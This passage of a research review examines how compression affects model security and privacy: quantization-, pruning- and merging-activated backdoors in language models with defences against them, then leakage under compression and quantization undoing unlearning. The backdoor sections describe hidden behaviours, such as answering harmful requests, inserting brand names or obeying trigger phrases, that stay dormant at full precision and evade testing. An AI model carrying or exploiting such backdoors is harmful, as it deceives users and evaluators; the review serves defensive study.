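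Most of this evidence comes from one research group at ETH Zurich, so separate experiments by Dardini and colleagues are a useful check. They prepared two translation models to swap "friend" and "enemy" when translating military messages from English into Ukrainian. Neither model swapped the terms at 16-bit precision, but after quantization the models swapped 56% to 85% of them. The messages were synthetic, the models had only about a billion weights, and the researchers ran each experiment once.

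### One model and 13 ways to activate it

All these attacks require the attacker to guess what the user will do to the model. When the ETH Zurich group repeated two of its own attacks, the quantization attack succeeded 96% of the time after NF4 rounding and 1% after pruning with Wanda. The pruning attack succeeded 67% of the time after Wanda and 8% after NF4. In October 2026 the group removed much of this limitation. Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) observed in *All-in-One* that quantization, pruning and merging all change the weights modestly. They prepared models to behave well at the published weights and badly at many nearby ones.

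The study used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, which each have about four to eight billion weights. For each model, the researchers built three versions whose behavior changed after their weights were modified. One then complied with harmful requests, one inserted a brand name into its answers, and one answered in Chinese when given a trigger phrase. The researchers tested 13 modifications: five kinds of 4-bit quantization, three methods that remove individual weights, two that remove whole layers, and three kinds of merging. Merging combines the weights of two models built from the same base, usually to give one model the skills of both.

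The attack's success rate was at least 20% in 137 of the 156 settings. The table gives most of the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Change to the model | Harmful requests answered (%) | Brand name inserted (%) | Trigger phrase works (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| NF4 | 76 | 97 | 95 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 45 | 17 | 95 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 53 | 86 | 89 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 11 | 92 | 78 |
| Wanda, 20% of weights removed | 94 | 47 | 46 |
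| SparseGPT, 20% of weights removed | 83 | 15 | 71 |
| ShortGPT, three layers removed | 95 | 5 | 50 |
| LaCo, three layers removed | 80 | 5 | 8 |
| Merging by task arithmetic | 98 | 100 | 94 |
| Merging by TIES | 97 | 46 | 97 |

Removing layers accounts for about half of the failures. After layers were removed with ShortGPT or LaCo, the four models inserted the brand name in at least 20% of replies in only two of eight settings, but they complied with at least 65% of harmful requests in all eight. Some of this compliance may be ordinary damage, since cutting layers could weaken refusals even in a model nobody has tampered with. Merging could also fail to activate the planted behaviour. Qwen3-4B inserted the brand name in 5% of replies before merging by TIES and in 1% afterward.

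The low GPTQ figure for the brand name depends heavily on the calibration data. In a follow-up test, success was 16% with C4, a collection of web text, but 94% with Wikipedia articles, 82% with a set of instructions and 95% with another large text collection. Two users who run the same software on the same download but calibrate on different data could therefore end up with very different models. At 8 bits, GPTQ activated the behaviour only 3% of the time. Building on a model that already had outliers raised the 8-bit GPTQ figure to 20% and success with LLM.int8() from 15% to 78%.

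The most reliable trigger was merging by task arithmetic, which adds up each model's changes from the shared base. It activated the behaviour at least 90% of the time in all 12 settings, even though the researchers had checked that the other model in each merge refused harmful requests. Someone trying to combine two useful models can therefore activate the behaviour without compressing anything.

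Harmless fine-tuning can also activate the hidden behavior, although Zhan and colleagues had not prepared the models for that. They fine-tuned two of the Llama models on Wikipedia text. After 100 steps, one inserted the brand name in 71% of replies and the other responded to its trigger phrase 93% of the time. After 1,500 steps, the rates were still 46% and 88%. When they fine-tuned on programming exercises instead, the first model almost never inserted the brand name, and the second responded to its trigger phrase at most 14% of the time before the effect faded. The experiment covered only one base model and two datasets, which is too few to predict which training data is risky.

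The doctored models did not fully match the originals. The Llama version built to answer harmful requests averaged 62.4% on five general tests, compared with 68.5% for the original, and its programming score fell from 63.4% to 51.8%. A user who expected an exact copy of Llama would notice the drop, but one who thought the model was a fine-tuned version might accept it as a side effect of the fine-tuning.

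### Whether anyone has used these attacks

Researchers built all the doctored models described above, and their studies document no attacker using one against real users. The studies show that the attacks are feasible but do not measure how common they are. The five malicious GGUF models that a scan found on Hugging Face in November 2026 worked through altered chat templates and hidden programs, so they are not examples of this attack.

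The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that no such models are in circulation, because neither file scans nor full-precision tests would detect one. Users might also blame its bad output on ordinary compression damage.

### Testing the copy that will run

The most direct defence is to test the exact file that users will receive, in the software that will run it. Dardini and colleagues say that this would have exposed the behaviour in all their experiments. Testers also don't need to work out how the attacker prepared the model. They do have to repeat the test after merging or fine-tuning, because approval of an earlier version doesn't apply to the new one.

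Frequent misbehaviour is easy to catch if the tester checks for the right kind. A model that inserts a brand name in 40% of replies has less than one chance in 20,000 of producing 20 clean replies in a row. But a tester who measures only refusals would not notice an advertisement or a security flaw in code. Comparing the full-precision and compressed models' replies to ordinary requests can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for.

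Trigger phrases are the main weakness of this approach. Zhan and colleagues tested their trigger-phrase models in 52 settings, and in 48 of them the changed model answered in Chinese at most 3% of the time without the phrase. Compression had made the backdoor usable, but a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have approved the model.

Trying several quantization methods and looking for disagreement can provide another warning. Dardini and colleagues prepared two translation models for 8-bit rounding and then used other formats:

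| Format used | NLLB, terms swapped (%) | M2M100, terms swapped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, as the attacker expected | 84.0 | 86.4 |
| NF4 | 46.3 | 5.5 |
| FP4 | 5.1 | 6.2 |

Switching to another format would have protected users of M2M100 but not all users of NLLB. The table also shows the danger of testing one format and deploying another, since NLLB's rate was 5% in FP4 but 84% at 8 bits. Comparing formats is less useful against attacks that cover many of them at once. If every compressed copy misbehaves in the same way, comparing them with each other won't reveal the attack, so the comparison has to include the full-precision model.

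### Adding noise and repairing the weights

Adding a small random number to each weight before quantization can push some weights into neighbouring intervals and break up the pattern the attacker prepared. In Egashira and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the right amount of noise raised the 8-bit Phi-2's share of secure completions from 18.5% to 97.5% with no loss of programming ability. A tenth as much noise raised it only to 32.6%, and ten times as much left the model barely able to program.

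The right amount of noise also varies between models. In the GGUF study, the amount that worked for Qwen2.5-3B reduced the quality of Llama-3.1-8B, which needed only a tenth as much. A defender who doesn't know what the attack does has no direct way to tell whether the noise was enough.

QVec, from Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, replaces random noise with a calculated change. It quantizes the model once to see which way each weight moves, then shifts the original weights in the opposite direction and quantizes again:

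$$W' = W - \alpha\,[Q(W) - W].$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. In the toy model, rounding lowers the first two weights from 0.12 and 0.38 to 0 and 0.267. With $\alpha = 0.3$, QVec raises them to 0.156 and 0.414 before rounding. This moves both into the next interval, so they round to 0.267 and 0.533, and the compressed model refuses again.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, QVec reduced the share of an 8-bit Gemma-2B model's replies that contained an inserted brand name from 92.9% to 0.07%. It did less well in FP4 against a model built to refuse ordinary requests, lowering refusals from 60.7% to 10.3%, while noise lowered them to 3.7%. Choosing $\alpha$ relies partly on measuring how often the attack still works, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do. QVec also can't help if an attacker has tampered with the quantization software, a case Yang and colleagues exclude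 from their claims.

Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, leave the compressed weights alone and add a correction to what each part of the network computes. They run 50 harmless prompts through the compressed model and, at each part, calculate what the full-precision weights would have produced from the same input. The differences tend to concentrate in a few directions. If $f_F$ is the full-precision calculation for one part and $f_Q$ the compressed one, the repaired version is

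$$f^{\star}(z) = f_Q(z) + [f_F(z) - f_Q(z)]\,P,$$

where $z$ is the input and $P$ keeps only the chosen directions. The choice matters a great deal. In one Qwen model with an attack success rate of 76%, restoring the 32 strongest directions reduced the rate to zero, while restoring 32 random ones left it at 64%.

Seo and colleagues compared their method with noise, QVec and QuantGuard, which changes whether individual weights round up or down. They tested every combination of four small models, three earlier attacks and three harmful behaviours, 36 in all. The first column of figures below gives each defence's worst result across these combinations, with each combination's result averaged over three formats. The second gives the average result against the outlier attack over eight settings in which the attack worked. The last gives the range of changes in general-knowledge scores across the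 four models, compared with no defence.

| Defence | Worst success rate, earlier attacks (%) | Success rate, outlier attack (%) | Change in knowledge score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 68.2 | 0 |
| Noise | 10.9 | 58.7 | −2.7 to +0.7 |
| QVec | 6.2 | 65.6 | −11.4 to −4.9 |
| QuantGuard | 63.0 | 69.4 | −0.3 to +1.4 |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 11.8 | 6.9 | +0.5 to +2.3 |
| ReQOR, all directions found | 11.3 | 0.3 | +0.9 to +3.2 |

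QVec's large quality losses may be partly due to the test's use of one fixed $\alpha$, which Yang and colleagues instead tune for each model. However, a fixed value is more realistic for a defender who knows nothing about the attack. Noise and QVec suppressed the earlier attacks but did little against outlier-based attacks, so a defense's success against one kind of attack is poor evidence that it will work against another.

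ReQOR has the best overall results, but those results come from its designers. Restoring every direction raised the average size of the compressed models from 2.81 to 4.90 GiB, about what uncompressed 16-bit copies would need. The version that restores 32 directions took 2.90 GiB. Both versions need the original weights and assume that the full-precision model is harmless, so they can't remove an ordinary backdoor that is already active in that model.

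None of these results shows how noise, QVec or ReQOR would perform against an attacker who had prepared for the defence. Seo and colleagues acknowledge this and say an attacker might evade ReQOR by keeping the differences small on harmless prompts, so that it corrects the wrong directions. In their main tests, Yang and colleagues used attacks that predate QVec. The October 2026 attack treats rounding error as roughly random, so adding noise might activate the behaviour instead of removing it, but Zhan and colleagues tested no defences.

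Defences against pruning attacks are less developed. In the pruning study, calibrating SparseGPT on harmful requests paired with refusals reduced the pruned Qwen2.5-7B's compliance with harmful requests from 86.7% to 3.7%, but also somewhat reduced its general ability. The same calibration data barely helped with Wanda, where compliance was still 90.3%. Fine-tuning the pruned model on a mixture that included refusals brought compliance close to zero within five steps, while fine-tuning on general instructions alone did not help. Both remedies require examples of the right behaviour, so users have to know what is wrong with the model before they can fix it.

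## Whether quantization and pruning reduce data leakage

Compression could plausibly either reduce leakage of memorized data or preserve it. Quantization and pruning discard detail, and memorized records are a form of detail, so a compressed model should leak less. But compression methods are also designed to preserve a model's outputs, which can include recited training passages, so memorized data could survive along with the model's abilities.

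Information theory implies that compressed weights computed from the original weights alone can't contain any information about the training data that the originals lacked. In practice, however, no attack recovers everything the weights contain, and compression could make some of that information easier to extract. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who sees only the model's predictions. As Liu and Zhu (2026) point out in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, rounding the weights changes the calculation behind each prediction, so nothing ensures that the new predictions reveal less than the old ones. The guarantee also fails if compression includes further training on the private records, as pruning often does.

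### Memorized passages at lower precision

Most research on compression and privacy measures membership inference, but *Bits and Memories* (Sasi, 2026) measured extraction. Sasi used the Pythia models because their developers have published lists of 64-token passages that each model memorized. Sasi ran the standard extraction test once per passage on three models, prompting the model with the first 32 tokens and checking whether it reproduced the other 32 exactly. The table shows the percentage of passages each model reproduced.

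| Model size (weights) | Uncompressed (%) | 8-bit (%) | NF4, 4 bits (%) | FP4, 4 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 75.6 | 73.4 | 29.4 | 17.6 |
| 410 million | 83.4 | 81.0 | 22.8 | 13.2 |
| 1 billion | 83.0 | 82.6 | 59.6 | 46.0 |

Rounding to 8 bits made almost no difference. In the 4-bit NF4 format, the largest model still reproduced 72% as many passages as before. Its perplexity on text like its training data rose only from 7.58 to 7.90, which Sasi counts as keeping 96% of its capability.

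To compare the two losses, Sasi defines $m$ as the share of extraction that remains and $c$ as the original perplexity divided by the new one. The selectivity is

$$s = \frac{\log m}{\log c}.$$

A selectivity $s$ above 1 means the model lost memorized passages faster than general ability. For the largest model in NF4, $m$ is 0.718 and $c$ is 0.959, so $s$ is about 8. Selectivity was above 1 for every 8-bit and 4-bit copy, including those Sasi made with a simpler rounding method.

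Sasi suggests that memorized text may depend on finely tuned weights that rounding easily disturbs. The measured drop may also reflect the scoring rule, which requires all 32 tokens of a passage to be correct. If rounding made each token wrong just 1% of the time, a model would complete only 72.5% of its memorized passages without a mistake, a drop nearly as large as the one Sasi measured in the largest model. A small loss of accuracy per token can therefore look like a large loss of memorized text, even though an attacker who obtains 31 correct tokens and one wrong one has still learned what the passage contains. The loss was more substantial in the 410-million-weight model, whose average run of correct tokens fell from about 28 to about 12.

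The claim that larger models keep more of what they memorized is weaker. The share kept was 39% for the smallest model, 27% for the middle one and 72% for the largest, so it did not rise steadily with size. NF4 also did much more general damage to the middle model than to the other two, raising its perplexity by 73%. How much a model keeps may depend on how well it tolerates rounding, and only indirectly on its size.

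This is one author's study of one model family, and the largest model it tested is far smaller than most models in use. It tested only passages that the original models were known to have memorized, so it would miss any that only a compressed copy reproduces. It also tried each passage only once, so it could have missed some that the compressed copies can reproduce. Even so, the largest model's results show that a good 4-bit copy can still reproduce much of what the original memorized.

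### Membership inference after rounding

Evidence from membership inference is more favorable to compression. Sasi cites a 2025 study of code models by Haque and colleagues, who found that these attacks became less effective at lower precision. But Pythia models can reproduce email addresses even though low-compute membership tests on them perform near chance, so less effective membership inference doesn't show that extraction has become harder.

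Results for image classifiers depend heavily on how coarsely the weights are rounded. In *Bits for Privacy*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2025) rounded the weights of trained classifiers to 4 bits, 2 bits and 1.58 bits. At 1.58 bits, each weight can take only three values, since $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$. They attacked the models with LiRA, using 64 reference models. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, LiRA identified 37.65% of the full-precision model's training images at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

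At 4 bits, both accuracy and leakage stayed close to the original model's. With AdaRound, which learns whether to round each weight up or down, the share of training images identified fell to about 22% at 2 bits and 0.31% at 1.58 bits. The 1.58-bit result is more than 99% lower than at full precision, but the model's accuracy also fell, from 70.2% to 62.4%. Accuracy dropped more on a harder set of images with 200 classes, from 58% to 33%. Keeping the last layer at a higher precision recovered most of that loss while leakage stayed low.

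*Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Fu, Li and Wang, 2026) compared six quantization methods and eight attacks. It found that 8-bit rounding had almost no effect on the attacks and that 4-bit rounding usually left them nearly as accurate as before. The table gives the results for RMIA, an attack related to LiRA that needs less compute. The 4-bit results are ranges across the six methods. Attack accuracy is the share of records that the attack classifies correctly, so guessing would score about 50%.

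| Network and data | Attack accuracy, full precision (%) | Attack accuracy, 4 bits (%) | Members found at 1% false positives, full precision (%) | Same, 4 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 pictures | 87.1 | 70.2–87.0 | 51.8 | 18.4–50.7 |
| MobileNetV2, CINIC-10 pictures | 77.8 | 53.4–65.8 | 7.8 | 4.4–6.6 |
| Small network, Texas records | 71.9 | 70.6–71.9 | 10.8 | 8.5–10.4 |
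| Small network, location records | 74.3 | 66.8–74.4 | 17.5 | 7.8–13.4 |

Fu and colleagues treat MobileNetV2 as the exception, because 4-bit rounding brought attack accuracy close to guessing. They trace this to the model's confidence. After rounding, ResNet-18 still had clearly different levels of confidence on training images and new images, but in MobileNetV2 the two levels moved closer together. However, at a 1% false-positive rate, between 56% and 84% of MobileNetV2's leakage remained, depending on the method, so judging by average accuracy alone would overstate the protection.

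The two studies seem to disagree about 2-bit models. Fu and colleagues found that attacks did little better than chance, but the models became almost useless, with accuracy on the training data dropping to about 1% in some cases. Zhang and colleagues' best 2-bit models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, and their leakage fell less. The results probably differ because Zhang and colleagues rounded only the weights, while Fu and colleagues also rounded the values passing through the network.

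One-bit networks show a similar tradeoff between leakage and accuracy. *Towards Privacy Aware Deep Learning for Embedded Systems* (Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar, 2020) tested image classifiers whose weights and internal values were nearly all either −1 or +1. For one of them, VGG13, attack accuracy fell from 58.7% at full precision to 52.7%, and test accuracy fell from 89.0% to 74.6%. Training the one-bit network to imitate the full-precision one raised test accuracy to 81.6%, but also raised attack accuracy to 55.0%.

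Defences applied during training reduce leakage much more than moderate quantization does. Training ResNet-18 with differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 5$ cut the accuracy of one of Fu and colleagues' attacks from 85.2% to 51.2% before any quantization. Quantizing that model to 8 bits lowered the attack's accuracy only to between 50.0% and 50.9%, depending on the method. Differential privacy also reduced the model's own accuracy more than the other defences they tested, and quantization reduced it further.

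### Predicting leakage without running an attack

All of these results depend on the attacks the researchers chose, and a stronger attack might find more leakage. Aubinais, Formont and colleagues (2026), in *An Indicator of Membership Inference Security in Post-Training Quantized Models*, look for a measure that doesn't depend on any particular attack. They start from membership inference security, which is 1 if no attack can beat guessing and close to 0 if some attack is almost always right. Calculating it directly takes too much computation, so they derive an indicator for comparing quantization methods.

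Each weight in a quantized model has only a few possible values, so the model can take only a finite number of forms. Training and rounding together determine which one it takes. If one form fits the data far better than the rest, almost any sample of records would lead to it, so the result reveals little about who was in the sample. If two forms fit almost equally well, a few records can decide between them, and the result can reveal a lot about whether those records were included.

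The indicator expresses this as

$$r = \frac{1}{2}\min_{k>1} \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_k - \ell_1]\big)^2}{\operatorname{Var}[\ell_k - \ell_1]},$$

where $\ell_1$ is the loss of the best form on a random record and $\ell_k$ is the loss of a rival. The numerator is large when the best form has a clear average lead. The denominator is large when that lead varies a lot from record to record. A higher $r$ means better protection, and the rival with the lowest ratio sets its value.

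Suppose the best form leads its closest rival by 0.02 on average. If the standard deviation of that lead is 0.2, $r$ is 0.005, and if it is 0.5, $r$ is 0.0008. Aubinais and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the remaining risk for large datasets shrinks roughly like $e^{-nr}$ or faster, where $n$ is the number of records. With 1,000 records, $e^{-nr}$ is about 0.007 in the first case and 0.45 in the second, so the level of protection can differ greatly even when the average lead is the same.

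Nobody can check every possible form of a real network, so Aubinais and colleagues estimate the indicator from quantized versions of the model saved during training. On synthetic data, the indicator ranked quantization methods in much the same order as a slower direct estimate. They also tried it on models that predict properties of molecules for drug discovery. The theorem applies only as datasets become very large, and the indicator doesn't guarantee that any particular model is safe. It could help a developer choose between two quantizers, but the developer would still need to test the finished model against attacks.

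### Releasing the original and a compressed copy

Publishers often offer the same model in several sizes. *CompLeak* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) shows that an attacker who can query more than one version may learn much more than from any single version. This is because compression tends to change a model's predictions more for records it was trained on than for others.

A made-up example shows why the comparison helps. The table gives each version's confidence in the right answer for three records.

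| Record | Original (%) | Compressed copy (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, in the training data | 97 | 88 | −9 |
| B, not in the training data | 97 | 96 | −1 |
| C, not in the training data | 89 | 88 | −1 |

The original alone can't separate A from B, and the compressed copy alone can't separate A from C. With both, A stands out.

To run the attack, Li, Gao and colleagues train their own original and compressed models on similar data. They then train a classifier to recognise membership from the two versions' predictions. Their main tests used VGG16, an image classifier, with these results:

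| Versions the attacker can query | Members found at 0.1% false positives (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 3.4 | 0.737 |
| 8-bit copy only | 3.2 | 0.729 |
| Original and a copy with 70% of weights pruned | 42.1 | 0.928 |
| Original and the 8-bit copy | 81.0 | 0.983 |
| Original and eight compressed copies | 95.7 | 0.999 |
| Eight compressed copies without the original | 8.8 | 0.806 |

In the earlier example of a million candidates with 1,000 members, the attack on the original model alone would flag 34 members and 999 non-members. With the 8-bit copy added, it would flag 810 members and still 999 non-members. The share of flagged records that are members would rise from about 3% to 45%.

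Access to a second model does not by itself explain the increase. When Li, Gao and colleagues paired the original with versions trained under slightly different settings, the attack classified at most 72.7% of records correctly, compared with 91.1% when the original was paired with its 8-bit copy. The eight compressed copies also leaked much less when the attacker couldn't query the original, so withholding the original would have removed most of the extra risk in this test.

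These results come from conditions that favour the attacker, who knows the model's design and compression settings, has data similar to the training set, and sees the probability the model assigns to every possible answer. The 8-bit copy was also trained further on the original records, which could have increased how much it leaks about them.

The effect was much smaller for language models. Li, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of sentences, then made 8-bit copies without further training. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the best attack on the original BERT found 1.1% of members, and adding the 8-bit copy left that figure unchanged. For GPT-2, the best single-model attack found 2.9%, while the attack using both the original and the 8-bit copy found 1.9%. When the attacks instead used the originals and copies with some layers removed, they found 1.6% for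 BERT and 2.4% for GPT-2. These results are far below the 81% reported above, although both models had trained on the same sentences for 30 passes.

How much a second, compressed copy helps an attacker also depends on what the attacker already has. Someone who has downloaded the original weights can quantize them, so they learn nothing new from a published copy made by ordinary rounding. The danger is greater when the developer offers both versions through a query service, or retrains the compressed version on private data. Li, Gao and colleagues recommend quantizing after training, without retraining. If retraining is unavoidable, they suggest using separate data of the same kind.

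### Pruning alone and pruning with retraining

Studies of pruning have produced conflicting results, partly because "pruning" can mean removing weights with or without retraining the model afterward. Sasi cites a 2025 study by Gupta and colleagues that found pruning reduced memorization. Duddu and colleagues saw a similar effect in small classifiers in 2020. As they set more weights to zero, both membership inference and the classifiers became less accurate.

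They then retrained the pruned networks on the original data, as is usual, to restore their accuracy. When pruning had been light or moderate, the attack was more accurate on the retrained network than on the unpruned one. They attribute this to fewer weights having to hold the same information, so that each one stored more about the training records. With very heavy pruning, retraining couldn't restore the network's accuracy, and leakage fell again.

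More recent work supports the concern but does not settle how often it applies. Shang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Defending Against Membership Inference Attacks on Iteratively Pruned Deep Neural Networks* that pruning a network in repeated rounds significantly increased memorization and made the network more vulnerable to membership inference. Li, Gao and colleagues, however, saw no increase in vulnerability when they attacked their pruned and retrained classifiers one at a time. The RMIA attack identified 3.4% of members in both the original VGG16 and a version with 60% of its weights removed, and 2.3% with 90% removed. They had taken steps to limit overfitting when training the original, which may partly explain the difference.

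The choice of retraining data also determines whose records are most exposed. In one experiment, Li, Gao and colleagues removed 80% of an image classifier's weights and retrained it on only a tenth of its training data. One membership inference attack classified 62.1% of records correctly when the members came from that tenth and 56.8% when they came from the rest. When the researchers retrained on nine tenths of the data, the figures were 59.6% and 57.4%. A developer who saves time by retraining on a small, carefully chosen set of private records may therefore expose those records the most.

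Large language models are often pruned with methods such as Wanda, which need sample inputs but no retraining, so the rise in leakage that Duddu and colleagues found may not apply to them. The finding becomes relevant if a developer later fine-tunes the pruned model on the original data to restore its performance.

### Reconstructing faces, palms and irises

Compression could affect model inversion differently from membership inference, because the attacker wants to know what a person looks like, and a model needs some of that information to recognise them. Liu and Zhu tested this on networks that identify people from faces, palm prints and irises. The attacker uses an image generator and adjusts its output until the network recognises the target person. Liu and Zhu counted an attack as successful only if a second, independent network also recognised the person in the generated image.

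The following figures are for RL-MIA, an attack that uses the network's confidence scores.

| Data | Accuracy, full precision → 4 bits (%) | People recovered, full precision → 4 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 79.0 → 74.4 | 57.9 → 53.6 |
| Palm prints | 99.0 → 60.1 | 54.0 → 32.0 |
| Irises | 95.2 → 21.3 | 90.7 → 34.0 |

The large drop in the attack's success on irises came from a network that was barely usable by then. The face network remained useful, but the attack on it was nearly as successful as before.

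Lower precision didn't steadily reduce the risk either. For palm prints, RL-MIA succeeded against 40% of people at 8 bits, 28% at 6 bits and 32% at 4 bits. BREP-MI, an attack that uses only the network's final answer, recovered 20% of people at full precision, 30% at 8 bits, 18% at 6 bits and 20% at 4 bits. The test covered only 50 people, so each person accounts for two percentage points and the smaller differences could easily be chance. Still, the 6-bit network was 98.0% accurate and cut RL-MIA's success by almost half, a much better result than at 4 bits.

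Liu and Zhu also developed a quantization method meant to regain accuracy without restoring the differences between people that an attacker exploits. On palm prints, their 4-bit network reached 96.6% accuracy, and RL-MIA recovered 26% of people. On irises, accuracy returned to 92.7%, but RL-MIA recovered 86.7% of people, so most of the risk returned too. They used test accuracy to choose which version of each network to keep, so the accuracy figures are probably a little too high.

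Some inversion attacks follow gradients through the network. Liu and Zhu found that one of these failed on copies quantized to 8 bits because the software supplied no usable gradients. This should not count as protection, since an attacker with the weights could rebuild the network in a format that supports gradients, as Agnihotri and colleagues did for their jailbreak search.

### Changes in leakage and their cost in accuracy

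The studies use different measures, so the sizes of the effects in this table aren't comparable from one row to another.

| Technique | Measure | Direction of effect | Cost in accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit rounding, Pythia | Exact reproduction | Almost none | Perplexity up by less than 2% | Sasi |
| 4-bit NF4, Pythia with 1 billion weights | Exact reproduction | Down, 83.0% to 59.6% | Perplexity up 4% | Sasi |
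| 4-bit rounding, image classifiers | Membership inference | Little change | Small | Zhang and colleagues |
| 1.58-bit rounding, CIFAR-100 | Membership inference | Down, 37.65% to 0.31% | 70.2% to 62.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Pruning without retraining | Membership inference | Down | Grows with the share removed | Duddu and colleagues |
| Light or moderate pruning, then retraining | Membership inference | Up | Retraining restores most of the loss | Duddu and colleagues |
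| Removing 60% of VGG16's weights, then retraining | Membership inference | No change, 3.4% | 74.1% to 73.8% | Li, Gao and colleagues |
| Offering VGG16 and its retrained 8-bit copy | Membership inference | Up, 3.4% to 81.0% | None | Li, Gao and colleagues |
| 4-bit rounding, faces | Model inversion | Slightly down, 57.9% to 53.6% | 79.0% to 74.4% | Liu and Zhu |
| 4-bit rounding, irises | Model inversion | Down, 90.7% to 34.0% | 95.2% to 21.3% | Liu and Zhu |

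## Removing training data from a model that will be quantized

A model quantized to 4 bits can still reproduce much of what the original memorized, so a developer who must delete particular records can't rely on compression to do it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to request deletion of their data. A publisher may also demand deletion of a book that the model can reproduce.

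Retraining from scratch without the records is too expensive for most language models, but it remains the standard of comparison for unlearning. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, call it the gold standard. A retrained model would still get some questions about a deleted news article right, because it could guess some answers from other sources.

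### Forgetting without ruining the model

Most unlearning methods start from the trained weights $\theta$ and minimize

$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The first term falls as the model gets worse at the unwanted text, the second rises if the model gets worse at everything else, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The simplest forgetting term, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse and has no natural stopping point. Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes smaller updates once the text is much less probable than it was under the original model.

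Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tried both methods without a retain term. The models scored zero on questions about the material they were meant to forget and the material they were meant to keep. Developers therefore add a retain term and take small training steps, both of which keep the weights close to their original values. The MUSE unlearning benchmark uses a peak learning rate of 0.00001, compared with 0.0003 for the pretraining of Llama-3-8B.

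### Forgotten text that returns at 4 bits

The same study was the first to show that quantization can undo unlearning. Its main tests used the MUSE benchmark, in which models must forget either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. Models unlearned using methods with a retain term kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision, but 83% after 4-bit quantization. Results at 8 bits were close to those at full precision. The table shows how closely each model's continuations matched the text of the novels, on a scale from 0 to 100.

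| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, plus training on retained text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, plus a penalty for changed predictions | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, plus training on retained text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, plus a penalty for changed predictions | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

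The 83% figure seems to compare each unlearned model at 4 bits with the original model at 4 bits. For gradient ascent with the prediction penalty, Zhang and colleagues report that 89% of the knowledge came back. The unlearned model's 4-bit score of 75.6 is 89% of the original's 4-bit score of 85.3, but only 76% of the original's score of 99.8 before rounding. Comparing the models at 4 bits is reasonable because it leaves out knowledge that rounding would have destroyed anyway.

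Usefulness scores were also evidence that rounding moved the model back toward the original. On the news articles, the same method's score for knowledge it was meant to keep rose from 23.1 to 45.8 after 4-bit rounding, whereas rounding the original model lowered that score. If a compressed model scores higher than its full-precision version, that is a reason to suspect that compression has undone the removal.

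### Why the text comes back

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that unlearning changes the weights too little. In the earlier rounding example, suppose unlearning moves the second weight from 0.26 to 0.24. Both values round to 0.267, so the compressed copy is the same as if nobody had unlearned anything. An 8-bit format, with steps of about 0.006 for that block, would store the two values as roughly 0.258 and 0.239. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou still gave this explanation in *Forgetting Only What Matters* (September 2026).

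Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, argue that a small update spread over many weights should survive rounding on average, even though rounding erases it in most individual weights. Suppose unlearning lowers a million weights by 0.02 each, and the quantization levels are 0.267 apart. If the weights lie evenly between the levels, about 75,000 of them will cross a rounding boundary, and each of those will fall by 0.267. The total change is 20,000, the same as before rounding.

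The argument fails if all the changes are in weights that stay within one interval around zero. Yuan and Yuan trace that pattern to bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose numbers get further apart as they get larger. Near 0.26 the gap is about 0.002. If a training step moves a weight there by 0.00001 and the software then rounds it to the nearest bfloat16 number, the weight returns to its old value, so even a thousand such steps would not change it. At MUSE's learning rate, essentially only weights smaller than about 0.004 can move, so the weight in the example would never have reached 0.24.

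Yuan and Yuan checked seven public unlearning repositories and found that five store weights this way by default on a single graphics processor. In the code for two widely used benchmarks, this storage method froze 83% to 95% of the trained weights. One of these programs keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights when it runs on several processors, so the same unlearning method can pass a quantization test on one setup and fail it on another.

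### Evidence that separates the two accounts

To isolate the cause, Yuan and Yuan changed only how the software stored the weights. They used NPO with a retain term to make Llama-2-7B forget the MUSE news articles, and repeated each version three times. One version used stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average, so small steps can add up. The scores measure overlap with those articles, and every version scored zero before compression.

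| Storage during unlearning | Weights changed (%) | Overlap in FP4 | Overlap after per-channel GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16, nearest number | 17 | 30.2 | 19.0 |
| bfloat16, stochastic rounding | 92 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 32 bits | 100 | 0.45 | 0.26 |

For comparison, the FP4 copy of a retrained model scored 20.0, and the FP4 copy of the original model scored 46.8. Keeping the optimizer's running averages at 32 bits made little difference when the weights were still rounded to the nearest bfloat16 number.

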